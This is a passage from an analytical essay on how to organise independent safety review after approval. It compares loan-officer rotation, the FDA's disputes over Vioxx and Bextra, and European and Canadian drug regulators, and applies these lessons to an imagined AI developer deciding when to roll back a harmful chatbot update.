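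Clear responsibility can improve reporting even without rotation. In *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015) studied a reform in 2002 and 2003 that gave individual loan officers at Chinese banks more authority. At the bank they examined, risk ratings predicted loan outcomes better after the reform. Ratings were also more informative when the officer and the branch president who approved the loan had worked together for longer. Separating two people who work together may therefore lose some information even if both are honest, especially if much of what they know is hard to write down.

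### Rotation as an alternative to a separate unit

Rotation and a separate reviewing unit both bring in someone who didn't make the original decision, but under rotation that person takes over both lending and reviewing. At first she can freely report problems with her predecessor's loans. Then she makes loans herself, and within a year or two she has problems of her own to hide. A separate unit could keep lending and reviewing apart permanently.

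The Argentine bank partly separated the two jobs. It often transferred firms to a specialist risk manager after they defaulted, but relied on the original officer to report trouble before then. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that one reason to combine the jobs is that borrowers may not cooperate with an officer whose only role is to find bad news. They did not compare rotation with a separate unit and do not say which works better.

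If officers are candid only when rotation is near, a bank could rotate them more often, but it would then lose knowledge of borrowers more often. In *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025) found that high staff turnover at Brazilian banks worsened the information the banks produced and increased their risk. Hertzberg and colleagues propose random rotation instead. Officers who expected to move but stayed had also become more candid, so a bank might get much of the benefit from a credible chance of replacement, with fewer handovers.

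Randomness might also help with the problem in India, because an officer who doesn't know her leaving date can't save her careless loans for the last month. Bhowal and colleagues found some support for this among loans that passed from one officer to another. Loans from officers who had completed their scheduled posting defaulted more than loans from officers whom the bank had moved early. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because they didn't have full details of why officers moved early.

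### From loans to software releases

The head of product who approved the memory update is in a similar position to an Argentine loan officer in her second year with a firm. If she knows that someone else will soon examine the same complaints and logs, she has a reason to report problems herself. The banking evidence suggests that this could improve her reports even before the other person finds anything.

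A company can also keep good records of its software. A reviewer can then rerun the old version, repeat the question about fever medicine and see the wrong dose. That gives her more evidence than an Indian loan officer has when trying to work out why her predecessor trusted a farmer. But approvals also depend partly on impressions, such as a tester's feeling that the assistant had become too familiar with users. If nobody writes these down, an approver who is about to change jobs can ignore them, and her successor won't be able to tell.

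The comparison works less well for harms that can't be reproduced. Banks define default, often as a certain number of days without payment, so everyone can agree on whether it has happened. There is no such definition for a chatbot gradually making someone more dependent on it. An approver who reported no problem might have been dishonest, mistaken or right, and a successor might never find out which.

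The typical Argentine firm borrowed from seven banks, so researchers could use the other banks' ratings to tell whether a firm had worsened or its loan officer had become more candid. An AI developer also lacks this kind of comparison. Only one company has the full logs for its assistant, so there is no second set of internal reports to help it tell whether an update was worse or its staff had become more open about problems.

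A three-year posting is also far too long to expose a problem in an update that the company will replace in six weeks. A bank's relationship with a firm is more like a manager's responsibility for a whole product, which may last through dozens of updates. But a manager often shares the approval with a committee. Sharing the blame could make it easier for each member to admit a mistake, or easier for all of them to ignore it, and the lending studies provide little evidence about which is more likely.

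A bank also loses its own money when a borrower defaults, so it has a reason to want bad news early. When a child gets the wrong dose, the family bears most of the harm. A developer may have to penalize silence deliberately, because most of that harm won't appear as a loss in its accounts. But a developer can do more with an early warning. A bank may be able to stop further lending, but it has already paid out the loan. A developer can withdraw the update the same day and prevent most of the wrong doses that would have followed.

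## What power the reviewing unit needs: the FDA record

How soon a company withdraws a harmful update depends partly on whether the people who discover the harm can order action. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and monitors their side effects, a separate safety office could only advise, and the office that had approved the drug decided whether to act. This arrangement led to a national controversy over the painkiller Vioxx, which left an unusually full public record of how it worked.

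### An office that could only advise

Before 2007, the FDA's Office of New Drugs decided whether a medicine could go on sale and what action to take if it later looked dangerous, such as strengthening the label, restricting distribution or proposing withdrawal. The Office of Drug Safety analysed reports of side effects and sent its findings to the Office of New Drugs. *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, called the safety office a consultant. The FDA objected that the two offices were equal partners, but GAO kept its wording because only the Office of New Drugs could make these decisions.

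The safety office looked fairly independent on the organisation chart. It had its own staff and budget, and its parent office ranked alongside the Office of New Drugs, which handled approvals. But the safety office was much smaller than the Office of New Drugs. In fiscal year 2005 it had 106 staff and spent $26.9 million, compared with 715 staff and $110.6 million.

Those totals exaggerate the gap, because the approving office spent most of its time on new applications. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009), a follow-up report, cites an FDA estimate that the safety office spent about 91% of its time on drugs already on sale, compared with about 11% for the approving office. Applying those percentages to the 2005 staff numbers gives the equivalent of about 96 people in the safety office and 79 in the approving office. The safety office was doing at least half of the work on drugs already on sale, but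 it could not decide what action to take as a result.

It had little control over its own agenda either. Its main safety division, with 47 staff, completed about 600 analyses in fiscal year 2004. The approving office requested 71% of them. The division started only 7%, about 42, on its own initiative, and that share had been falling. The reviewers were therefore less likely to examine a drug if the approving office had no doubts about it.

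The safety office and its predecessors also had eight directors in ten years, four of them temporary, so a safety dispute could easily outlast the director who was supposed to argue it. The head of the FDA's drug centre, who ultimately oversaw both offices, told GAO that the turnover had hurt the staff's work and morale.

Safety staff often didn't learn what had happened to their reports, and several described sending analyses into a "black hole". The director of the approving office conceded that his staff probably didn't explain why they had rejected recommendations. The safety office kept no record of what happened to the recommendations either. When GAO asked the office what safety actions its staff had recommended in 2004, it couldn't produce a summary.

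The approving office also set the agenda for most meetings of the FDA's outside expert committees. In February 2004 it stopped a safety epidemiologist from presenting his finding that antidepressants were linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. It considered the analysis too preliminary, because drug companies might have classified the events inconsistently, and asked outside experts to reclassify them. The epidemiologist had warned that this would take months and proposed discouraging most antidepressant prescriptions for children in the meantime. In October 2004, after the outside review, the FDA asked for its strongest label warning on all antidepressants. The heads of the approving office and the drug centre later told GAO that restricting his presentation had been a mistake.

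### The dispute over Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's Vioxx in May 1999. Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 people took either a high dose of Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Those on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the other group. Senator Charles Grassley said at a hearing he chaired in November 2004 that Merck gave the FDA the results in June 2000, but the label didn't change until April 2002 (transcript in Senate Finance Committee, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx*, 2005).

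The safety office had no clear warning to give at first. In 2001 its staff examined reports of heart problems among Vioxx users and concluded that they couldn't show the drug was responsible. GAO explains that many users were elderly people with arthritis, who have a fairly high rate of heart problems anyway.

David Graham, the safety office's associate director for science and medicine, looked for better evidence in a nearly three-year study with the health provider Kaiser Permanente. By August 2004 the study had found that heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths were 3.7 times as common with high-dose Vioxx as with a competing drug, Celebrex, and 1.5 times as common with the low dose. Graham concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high dose.

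In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) told the senators that this conclusion had provoked an "explosive response" from the approving office. He said he was told, in effect, to change it or lose permission to present the study at a conference. The head of the approving office suggested by email that he change it because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. Graham said that at a meeting on 22 September, none of the senior managers present from the two offices thought there was a Vioxx safety issue to deal with. One of the managers from his own office called the study "a scientific rumor". Merck withdrew Vioxx eight days after the meeting.

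The FDA gave a different account. In *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, Kweder (2004), deputy director of the approving office, testified for the agency that scientists in both offices had questioned the study's design and statistics. They had also pointed out that the label already advised against taking the high dose for more than five days. She said Graham revised his conclusions voluntarily and presented the study in August with a disclaimer. He delivered the first draft of his full report on 30 September, the deadline he had asked for and the day Merck withdrew the drug.

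The public testimony doesn't establish how much pressure Graham was under. But in both accounts, he sought his managers' clearance for his conclusions, and the office that had approved the drug helped criticise those conclusions. Even if every criticism was scientifically sound, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the office was assessing the science or defending its own decision.

Delay may have harmed many people. Graham applied the risks found in two Merck trials to the number of people taking Vioxx, and estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Spread evenly over five years, that would be about 340 to 530 a week. Kweder warned at the hearing that such figures come from a mathematical model with many assumptions, and said that deaths in the two arms of VIGOR had been equal.

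Graham's testimony makes it doubtful that Vioxx would have come off the market sooner if the safety office had had binding authority. The office's senior managers would have held that authority, and by his account they saw no problem with Vioxx in late September 2004. He called them the second-greatest obstacle to dealing with dangerous drugs, after the approving divisions, because they saw their job as pleasing the approving office. They might have been bolder if they hadn't had to persuade that office. But a company that gives its reviewing unit the power to order a rollback should also ask who in the unit can use that power and whom that person needs to please.

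Merck withdrew Vioxx because another of its trials, which compared an ordinary dose with a placebo, found more heart attacks and strokes from the eighteenth month onwards. At that time the FDA generally couldn't require a company to run a new trial of a drug that was already on sale. Neither office had this power, which may have been the binding authority that mattered most for Vioxx.

### Bextra and the time it takes to persuade

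Bextra, a painkiller of the same class, is a better example of how a disagreement ordinarily proceeds because there was no public fight over it. The drug sometimes caused severe and even fatal skin reactions. The appendices to GAO's 2006 report are detailed enough to reconstruct a fairly exact timeline.

| Date | Safety office | Approving office and FDA |
|---|---|---|
| September 2002 | Finds more reports of serious skin reactions than for similar drugs and supports a label change | Agrees, and the FDA announces a new label in November |
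| July 2003 | Recommends adding another skin reaction to the label | Does not respond |
| March 2004 | Recommends a boxed warning, the most serious kind, and a guide for patients | Disagrees |
| June 2004 | Compares Bextra with an old antibiotic at the approving office's request, but calls the comparison inappropriate | Its medical officer maintains that the comparison is appropriate |
| August 2004 | Compares Bextra with three other arthritis drugs and again finds a higher rate | Accepts the case and asks the manufacturer for a boxed warning |
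| December 2004 | | The FDA announces the boxed warning |
| April 2005 | | The FDA asks the manufacturer to withdraw Bextra, and it agrees |

By March, the safety office had found that the reactions were 8 to 13 times as common as with similar drugs, but it needed five months and two more analyses to win the argument for the boxed warning. Binding authority would have prevented most of that delay. It wouldn't necessarily have prevented the next four months of delay, between the FDA's request and its announcement, because the FDA had no explicit power to order a new label and had to negotiate with the manufacturer.

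The disagreement doesn't explain the whole delay before the withdrawal. The safety office had asked for a warning, not a withdrawal, and the FDA later acted partly because of evidence that Bextra also harmed the heart. Even in February 2005, outside experts voted 17 to 13 that Bextra should stay on sale.

Safety concerns could lead to action sooner when the two offices agreed. In April 2001 a safety evaluator told the approving office about deaths among people taking Baycol, a cholesterol drug. A medical officer there also found the reports alarming, and the manufacturer withdrew Baycol in August. The speed may instead be because the evidence was clearer than in other cases. GAO chose a few cases as illustrations and didn't judge the science in any of them, and several FDA staff told it that the offices agreed most of the time.

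Approvers as well as safety reviewers at the FDA were concerned about the heartburn drug Propulsid, which could cause dangerous heart rhythms. A medical officer in the approving office argued for withdrawing it, and some staff in both offices wanted stronger action, but the FDA chose to strengthen the label instead. A study later found that a 1998 warning had not significantly reduced prescriptions to people who should not have been taking the drug. A reviewing unit therefore needs the authority to reopen a case when a mild remedy fails, whoever chose it.

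### When the reviewers may be wrong

In November 2002 the safety office's staff recommended withdrawing Arava, an arthritis drug, because they believed it was causing liver failure. If the staff had had binding authority, patients who needed the drug might have lost access to it.

The approving office had already set up a panel of senior staff, including managers from both offices, to review 16 American cases of liver failure. Most of the panel thought Arava was the likely cause in only two. Outside consultants, including two liver specialists, found no cases that Arava had definitely caused, though they thought it was a possible cause in some. In March 2003 an outside committee voted unanimously that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. The safety office's director also rejected his staff's recommendation. Arava stayed on sale with stronger warnings.

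This was an imperfect test of the reviewers' judgement, because the approving office had not let them present their analysis to the committee. A second safety evaluator, who had not worked on the first analysis, had also found a possible link in 13 foreign cases. Still, several groups of experts looked at the evidence, and most disagreed with the reviewers. The leaders of the drug centre accused the reviewers of a bias towards finding as large a risk as possible. This alleged bias resembles the excessive caution that outsiders showed in experiments on inherited investments.

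Graham, who had helped write the Arava recommendation, testified that he had called for the withdrawal of 12 drugs in his career and that only two were still on the market. That suggests he rarely raised false alarms, but this is his own account, and a drug's withdrawal doesn't prove that it should have been withdrawn.

### How sure a reviewer has to be

Graham also complained about the standard of proof. A company normally has to show with 95% certainty that a drug works before the FDA approves it, which protects patients from useless drugs. According to Graham, the FDA then demanded the same certainty that an approved drug was harmful, which protected the drug. He compared this to treating a pistol with 100 chambers as unloaded because it held only 90 bullets.

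The comparison is loose, because a statistical test at the 95% level does not give a 95% probability that a drug is harmful. But he was right that the two mistakes have different costs. Suppose p is the probability that a suspected harm is real, H is the harm per day that a restriction would prevent if so, and B is the benefit per day that users would lose. Restricting the product is worthwhile if

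p × H > B, or p > B/H.

If the suspected harm is five times as large as the benefit at stake, a probability of harm above 20% is enough to justify acting. Waiting for a 95% probability makes sense only if the benefit is almost as large as the harm. This simple rule leaves out the value of waiting a few days for better evidence, and someone still has to put harms and benefits on the same scale.

GAO found that the FDA had no established criteria for deciding which safety action to take or when, so decisions often depended on the judgement of whoever was reviewing the data. GAO thought criteria might have settled some of the disputes sooner. Giving the safety office binding authority without criteria would have moved that personal judgement from one office to another.

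The offices also trusted different evidence. The approving office, run by physicians, relied mainly on clinical trials, which assign the drug to patients at random, while the safety office relied on side-effect reports and studies of ordinary patients. Ordinary patients are more varied than trial participants, and studies can follow them for longer, but those who take a drug may differ from those who don't in ways unrelated to the drug. According to GAO, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, found in 2006 that approving staff often regarded the safety office's kind of evidence as "soft". If only approvers choose the standard of evidence, they can reject most of what a reviewing unit can produce.

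### What the reformers proposed

Grassley thought the FDA might need an independent drug safety office. At the Senate Finance Committee hearing, he said it made no sense to keep reviewers "under the thumb" of the office that put drugs on the market. Senator Max Baucus argued that people tend to defend a decision when told it was a mistake. Graham also saw an inherent conflict of interest in having the same group approve a drug and act against it. He recalled that in the late 1970s an expert panel had recommended an entirely separate safety operation with full regulatory powers, and that the FDA had never created one.

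Kweder replied that she thought the existing system worked very well. When Baucus pressed her, she said she had no objection to an independent office and that the idea deserved study.

Senator Michael Enzi argued against reviewing safety separately. In the Senate HELP Committee's *FDA's Drug Approval Process* (2005), a hearing transcript, he said that "benefits and risks must be weighed on the same scale", and that a drug patients can't get may be safe but can't be effective. This is a serious objection to a unit that considers only harm. Vioxx appeared to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers, and a reviewer who ignored that would have misjudged the drug.

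However, Enzi's objection is weaker against a separate unit that also considers benefits. The FDA's final reasons for withdrawing Bextra included the lack of evidence that it did anything that other painkillers couldn't. A separate reviewer with access to the trial data and to people who understood it could have made the same judgement. The FDA had a practical reason for leaving most decisions with the approving office, because the people who understood the data already worked there.

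In *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), the Institute of Medicine recommended a middle course in which the two offices would share authority over safety actions after approval. According to GAO, the Institute considered the offices' imbalance in authority, formal role and resources a major obstacle to a healthy culture at the drug centre.

Two offices that share authority need a rule for disagreements. Suppose each office would act on 70% of real harms and 10% of false alarms, and that they judge independently. If both must agree before the FDA restricts a drug, it will act on 49% of the real harms and 1% of the false alarms. If either office can act alone, it will act on 91% of the real harms but also 19% of the false alarms. These numbers are invented, and two offices looking at the same data would agree more often than independent judges would. But a company that tells two units to decide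 together without saying what happens when they disagree still leaves an important choice open.

### What the FDA changed

The FDA's first change was to create the Drug Safety Oversight Board in spring 2005. The board, made up mostly of FDA officials, advised the head of the drug centre on important safety questions. Members who had worked on a drug's approval or safety review couldn't vote on that drug. But the board could only make recommendations, and its members included managers who oversaw approvals. By February 2006 nobody had brought it a formal dispute between the approval and safety offices.

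Congress then gave the FDA as a whole more power. According to GAO, a 2007 law let the agency require companies to study serious risks after approval and carry out plans for managing them, and let it fine companies that refused. The law also increased the money available for safety work. The safety office's funding rose from about $31 million in fiscal year 2006 to $71 million in fiscal year 2008, and its staff grew from 114 at the start of fiscal year 2008 to 193 in September 2009.

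In June 2008, the FDA's approving office and its safety office signed a memorandum saying that both would contribute equally to decisions about drug safety, a principle the FDA called "Equal Voice". In most cases, however, the approving office kept the final decision. The safety office gained a stronger position in the discussion, but not the shared authority that the Institute of Medicine had wanted.

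In the memorandum, the FDA also promised to transfer three powers to the safety office, by then renamed the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology. By November 2009 the office had received one, the power to approve or reject the brand names companies proposed for new drugs. Reviewing names prevents some medication errors, but it is part of the approval stage. The other two powers concerned reviewing certain safety studies of drugs already on sale, and the FDA had set no date for transferring them. Officials said the safety office first needed more staff and more experience leading such work.

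The one transfer also left the staff involved with little time to study medication errors with drugs that patients were already taking. Their reviews of brand names had legal deadlines, and they estimated that this sort of pre-approval work took about 90% of their time. Other safety staff told GAO that requests from the approving office still took up most of their time. An average reviewer received about 44 side-effect reports a day, and reviewers said they couldn't read them all. If a company gives its reviewing unit tasks with launch deadlines, those tasks will probably crowd out work without deadlines.

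### Whether the FDA then acted faster or better

GAO concluded in 2009 that it was too early to judge the reforms. Its best evidence was the opinion of 52 FDA employees who worked on drug safety. Of these, 39 said the safety office had gained influence since 2006, and several of its staff said they now consistently received replies to their reports. In the approving office, 14 of 22 employees considered the safety office an equal partner, but 17 of 30 in the safety office said the approving office's view still carried more weight. GAO warned that these employees might not represent their colleagues.

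A safety office can gain influence without reducing harm. GAO did not compare how long the FDA took to act on a signal before and after the reforms, and the FDA's records would have made that hard. Its new tracking system held 394 open safety issues in July 2009 but couldn't produce a summary of what the safety office had recommended or how each issue had ended.

Counting withdrawals wouldn't have answered the question either. Kweder told the Senate Finance Committee that the FDA's withdrawal rate had held steady for decades at 2.7% of approved drugs. She complained that critics had cited both high and low numbers of withdrawals as evidence that the FDA was too close to the industry.

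Any effect of the safety office's new position would also have been hard to isolate, because the FDA's legal powers, budget, staff and access to patient data grew too. The FDA's history is good evidence of how an advisory office can be ignored, but not of how a safety office would perform if it could order action itself.

### From drug labels to rollbacks

Delay matters even more for software. Suppose the reviewing unit at the imagined company can only advise, and it takes five months to convince the head of product about the memory update, as long as the safety office took to win the argument over Bextra. At 200 wrong doses a day, that delay would mean about 30,000 wrong doses. If the company replaces its updates every six weeks, it would replace this one before anyone had decided what to do, and the fault might pass into the next version.

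A developer can also give reviewers binding authority with less risk than the FDA could, because its restrictions are easier to reverse. Once a drug leaves the market, patients have to change treatment, and the manufacturer may never bring it back. A developer can switch off memory in health conversations on Monday and restore it on Thursday. It could therefore let reviewers order a temporary restriction on fairly weak evidence, but require stronger evidence and a weighing of the benefits for a permanent one. If the reviewers were wrong, as the FDA's may have been about Arava, users would lose the feature for a few days.

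Temporary power wouldn't help with harms that take months to establish, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, because reviewers would run out of time before they had an answer. The FDA's safety office had a similar problem in 2001, when it couldn't settle the Vioxx question from side-effect reports. For these harms, reviewers need the power to obtain evidence, for example by requiring the training team to keep certain logs or to hold the update back from a comparison group.

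A reviewing unit can have useful powers besides ordering restrictions. The FDA's reviewers would have been harder to ignore if they had been entitled to choose more of their own investigations, present their findings to whoever made the decision, and receive a written answer by a fixed date. These rights would place little burden on a company. They would help even if the company gave its reviewers binding authority, because a unit that investigates only what the approvers ask about will seldom have a reason to use that authority.

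The reviewers also need a way to appeal that doesn't lead back to the same manager. The FDA had a procedure for scientists who believed that a decision endangered the public, but the head of the drug centre helped decide which disputes to hear and then made the final ruling. GAO found that, as of July 2009, nobody had used the procedure to resolve a dispute, although 13 of the 52 employees it questioned had had a disagreement that serious. Six of the 13 hadn't known about it.

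## What comparisons between drug regulators show

Other regulators judge many of the same drugs as the FDA but are organised differently. Comparing regulators is useful because we can't tell from the FDA's history what would have happened to Vioxx or Bextra under a different structure. If separating approval from later review helps, regulators that separate them more fully should act sooner on dangerous drugs or make fewer mistakes about them.

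### Europe's two committees

The approval committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), formally the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, recommends whether a drug should go on sale throughout the European Union, and the European Commission grants the licence. Until July 2012 the same committee also reassessed drugs that later looked dangerous. A working party advised it on safety (Bhasale, Sarpatwari and colleagues, 2021, *Postmarket Safety Communication for Protection of Public Health*), and national regulators made most final decisions about side effects.

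The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) has led these reassessments since then. *Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee* (Raine, 2017), a presentation by its chair, lists one member from each EU country, six experts chosen by the Commission, and representatives of patients and health professionals.

The risk committee weighs the evidence of harm against the drug's benefits and makes a recommendation, which can range from no action to withdrawal. Under EMA's procedure, the recommendation goes to the approval committee if any drug under review has a central EU licence. If national regulators licensed all of them, it goes to a group representing those regulators. For centrally licensed drugs, the European Commission then makes a decision that binds every member state.

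The risk committee can therefore only advise, but it is in a stronger position than the FDA's safety office was. *Pharmacovigilance Referrals*, Stadler's master's thesis on these reviews, reports that the risk committee has 60 days to assess an urgent case and the approval committee has up to 30 more. The approval committee has to give reasons if it departs from the advice.

The risk committee doesn't fully control its agenda, because only the Commission can formally start the main kind of reassessment for centrally licensed drugs (EMA, *Questions and answers*). The two committees also aren't fully independent of each other. The risk committee advises on monitoring plans before the EU approves a drug, and members of the approval committee comment on the risk committee's draft reports. Chatzopoulou, Leiva Eriksson and Eriksson (2020) point out in *Improving Risk Assessment in the European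 Food Safety Authority* that EMA's scientific committees represent all the member states, so one national regulator can have staff on both.

### When the approval committee rejects the advice

Strontium ranelate, sold as Protelos and Osseor, prevents fractures in people with osteoporosis but can harm the heart. The approval committee reassessed it in 2012 and kept it on sale with changes to its licence. In January 2014 the risk committee recommended suspending it. According to EMA's *PRAC recommends suspending use of Protelos/Osseor*, treating 1,000 patients for a year prevented about 15 new spinal fractures, 5 non-spinal fractures and 0.4 hip fractures. The risk committee considered this benefit too small to justify the risks. The approval committee disagreed, and the drug stayed on sale for patients who had no alternative. The approval committee thought that screening these patients for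 heart disease would reduce the risk enough, according to the NHS's *European Medicines Agency recommends that strontium ranelate Protelos remain available*.

The committees also disagreed over ulipristal acetate, a treatment for fibroids (non-cancerous growths in the womb) that doctors had linked to serious liver damage. In September 2020 the risk committee advised taking it off the market because it had found no way to identify the patients most at risk and no measure that would protect them, according to EMA's *PRAC recommends revoking marketing authorisation of ulipristal acetate for uterine fibroids*. EMA's *Ulipristal acetate for uterine fibroids* reports that in November the approval committee accepted this assessment of the liver risk but kept the drug available to premenopausal women for whom surgery was impossible or had failed.

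Both times, the approval committee chose the milder action for a drug it was responsible for. The approvers may have been defending their own decisions, but the reasons they gave also fit an honest disagreement about which patients mattered most. With ulipristal, the risk committee had looked for patients who could take the drug safely, while the approval committee looked for patients with the most to gain. It is hard to say which committee was right without knowing how those patients fared afterwards. Outsiders can at least follow the argument over strontium ranelate, because EMA's *Protelos and Osseor* (2014) contains both committees' conclusions.

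Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the approval committee departs from the risk committee's advice. *A description of medicines related safety issues evaluated through a referral procedure* (2020) classifies the risk committee's recommendations on 51 safety issues up to June 2019, but its summary doesn't give the number that the approval committee rejected. The approval committee has a say only in cases that involve centrally licensed drugs. EU Monitor reports that these made up only nine of the 31 safety cases sent to the risk committee between July 2012 and December 2014.

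### Europe before and after 2012

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is in *Benefit-risk reassessment of medicines* (Bouvy, Huinink and De Bruin, 2016). It identified 73 reassessments that the approval committee completed between 2001 and 2012, and 19 of them (26%) ended with a drug leaving the market. In the risk committee's first 18 months, about 30% of reassessments ended that way. The risk committee was receiving about 19 cases every 18 months, so the difference is roughly one drug.

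The withdrawal rate has also varied since the risk committee took over. The committee recommended withdrawal for seven substances across the 51 issues it had assessed by mid-2019. EMA's *Report on pharmacovigilance tasks* records four withdrawals among 17 cases completed between 2019 and 2022. The two counts may treat suspensions differently, and a higher withdrawal rate could reflect worse approvals as easily as better review.

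Bouvy and colleagues' data allow a rough check on whether the approval committee once protected recent approvals. Among reassessments that each covered a single drug, 6 of the 17 that finished within about five years of the drug's launch led to suspension or withdrawal (35%). For older drugs with a known launch date, the figure was 13 of 42 (31%). If the committee had protected recent approvals, the figure for newer drugs might have been lower than for older ones. But the numbers are small, the newer drugs may have had worse problems, and national regulators had approved some of them.

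The average drug had been on sale for almost 19 years when it was reassessed. Most of the people who approved it had probably moved on, so staff may have reviewed their own decisions less often under the old arrangement than the organisation chart suggests. At an AI developer, the people who approved a two-week-old update would usually still be there when it was reviewed.

The 2012 reform also changed much more than who led the reassessments. Raine's presentation lists legal deadlines, binding outcomes, more openness and a role for patients among the changes or aims. In an assessment on eu.dk, the Commission concludes that the new law made reassessments more efficient and improved the identification of key evidence. The Commission may be right, but it was judging its own reform, and any improvement could have come from the deadlines rather than the change in who led the reassessments.

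The FDA's warning about Propulsid failed, and first remedies sometimes fail under the new arrangement too. In four of the 51 cases, the risk committee had to reassess the same risk because earlier recommendations hadn't worked. One concerned valproate, an epilepsy drug. Raine reports developmental disorders in up to 30–40% of preschool children exposed to it in the womb, and an 11% risk of birth defects.

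### Canada's separate directorates

Health Canada also divides the work. Its Marketed Health Products Directorate monitors drugs on sale and communicates risks to the public. The directorates that approve new drugs are responsible for changes to the prescribing information, the official instructions for using a drug. A safety reviewer who finds a new danger therefore needs those directorates to change the instructions.

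In Canada, according to Bhasale and colleagues, one department recommended a safety measure, another dealt with the company, and the company could choose whether to comply. In 2011 Canada's Auditor General found that this division of responsibility and poor procedures for carrying out recommendations were contributing to inaction and delay.

Some of this delay might have occurred even in a single directorate, because Health Canada had no power to recall a dangerous drug until Parliament passed Vanessa's Law. Health Canada had also devoted three times as much money and staff to approving new drugs as to the safety of drugs already on sale, according to a researcher writing in The Conversation. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* (Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin, 2018) similarly put the share of resources for evaluating drugs after approval at 20–25%. Canada's record is a warning against separating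 the two jobs without giving reviewers a clear way to get a decision, but it doesn't show that one combined directorate would have done better.

### France and Mediator

Mediator (benfluorex) was a treatment for some people with diabetes that also suppressed appetite. The French company Servier sold it in France from 1976 to 2009. EU regulators had reason to worry by 1997, when a chemically similar drug, fenfluramine, left the market. Both drugs were suspected of causing heart valve disease and dangerously high blood pressure in the lungs.

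According to Stadler, the French regulator ordered extra monitoring of Mediator (benfluorex) in 1998. Servier, the drug's manufacturer, stopped selling it in Spain in 2003, citing commercial reasons, and the French regulator restricted its uses in 2007. EMA recommended withdrawing it throughout the EU only at the end of 2009, more than ten years after the first warning inside the French regulator. Stadler cites an estimate of 500 to 2,000 deaths.

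France's regulator made the decisions but relied heavily on companies for the analysis. Wiktorowicz and colleagues write that it lacked the money and expertise to enforce its safety standards, so companies hired their own experts to assess their compliance. A French government inspectorate later found that institutional cooperation with the industry had delayed action on the drug Mediator. This resembles regulatory capture more than approvers' attachment to their own decisions. Moving post-approval review to another office would not have helped much if that office had depended on the same companies.

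The French government responded by creating a new medicines agency, with rules on links between drug makers and health experts. It also set aside money for independent research on side effects. In late 2012 the EU closed the gap that Spain had exposed. Companies now have to say whether they are withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, and if a member state withdraws one for those reasons, an EU review starts automatically.

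France soon used the EU's new procedure for tetrazepam, a muscle relaxant that French data had linked to severe skin reactions. It notified EMA on 20 December 2012, and the risk committee recommended suspension 16 weeks later, although 13 members disagreed. Those 16 weeks can't fairly be compared with the decade it took to deal with Mediator, because the decade is counted from the first warning, whereas the 16 weeks began after France had concluded that tetrazepam's risks were unacceptable.

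### Four regulators and 7% agreement

One research group collected the safety advisories that regulators in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States issued between 2007 and 2016. A member of the group, writing in The Conversation, counted 1,441 warnings about 680 drug risks. Bhasale and colleagues report that all four regulators warned about only 40 (7%) of the 573 risks involving drugs approved in all four countries.

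The low figure looks alarming, but unanimity among four regulators is a demanding test. Suppose each of them independently warned about half of all risks. All four would warn about 1/16 of the risks and at least one would warn about 15/16, so a study like this one would find full agreement on

(1/16) / (15/16) = 1/15 ≈ 7%.

If each regulator independently warned about 70% of risks, all four would still warn about only 24% of them. Real regulators don't decide at random, and they can read each other's warnings, but 7% agreement could arise even if none of them was especially negligent. The calculation also leaves out risks where all four agreed by not issuing a warning.

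Regulators can also agree that a drug is dangerous but respond differently. One may publish an alert while another changes the prescribing information. The study counted only advisories. A missing or late warning also doesn't prove that a regulator was wrong. In 2020 the article in The Conversation criticised Canada for leaving ulipristal on sale after Europe had suspended it. Later that year Europe's approval committee decided to keep the drug available to some women, with restrictions.

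The study would be a poor test of separation even if warnings measured the quality of review perfectly, because the regulators' structures were too similar. The United States, Canada and Australia all had separate units to monitor marketed drugs, but the units that approved drugs were responsible for changes to the prescribing information. Britain belonged to the EU's system, which changed in the middle of the study. Regulators with similar structures could still act at very different speeds. The FDA warned about serious bleeding from the blood thinner dabigatran in mid-2013, and Health Canada did so more than 18 months later.

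National regulators have also disagreed about drugs that the same central body had approved. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* covers 53 new drugs that EMA had approved and that later led to a warning or withdrawal in at least one of four EU countries. All four national regulators issued a safety communication for only 17 of these drugs. France's regulator issued one for 50 drugs and Spain's for 21. Most of these drugs' time on the market fell before the 2012 reform, so the reform can't explain much of the difference.

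### Other reasons why regulators differ

A regulator that approves drugs quickly may have more harm to find later. Bhasale and colleagues cite North American studies in which drugs from faster approval programmes had more safety warnings and withdrawals, although a European study found no such link. In an older comparison, withdrawals were more common in Britain and France than in the United States, but this could reflect riskier approvals there rather than better review.

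The regulators also worked under different laws. EU law requires regulators to tell the public about important safety concerns, but Canadian law does not. European regulators commonly have companies send warning letters to doctors, but the FDA can compel a company to send one only as part of a special risk plan. The number of letters would therefore depend partly on what the law allowed.

Reporting rules affect how much evidence reviewers see. Wiktorowicz and colleagues explain that companies in the United States must report every adverse event, whether or not they suspect the drug caused it, while the international standard covers only suspected reactions. The FDA also pays independent researchers to search health records, whereas EMA has relied more on studies by the companies themselves. So if the FDA noticed a danger before EMA did, better data might be the reason.

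None of these studies isolates the effect of separating approval from later review. A convincing study would follow several regulators that changed their structure at different times and measure how long each took to act after the first credible evidence of harm. It would also need to distinguish justified actions from false alarms. Australia is one possible case, because in 2017 it merged its expert committee on the safety of marketed drugs into a committee that also advises on approvals.

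## How far apart to place the two units

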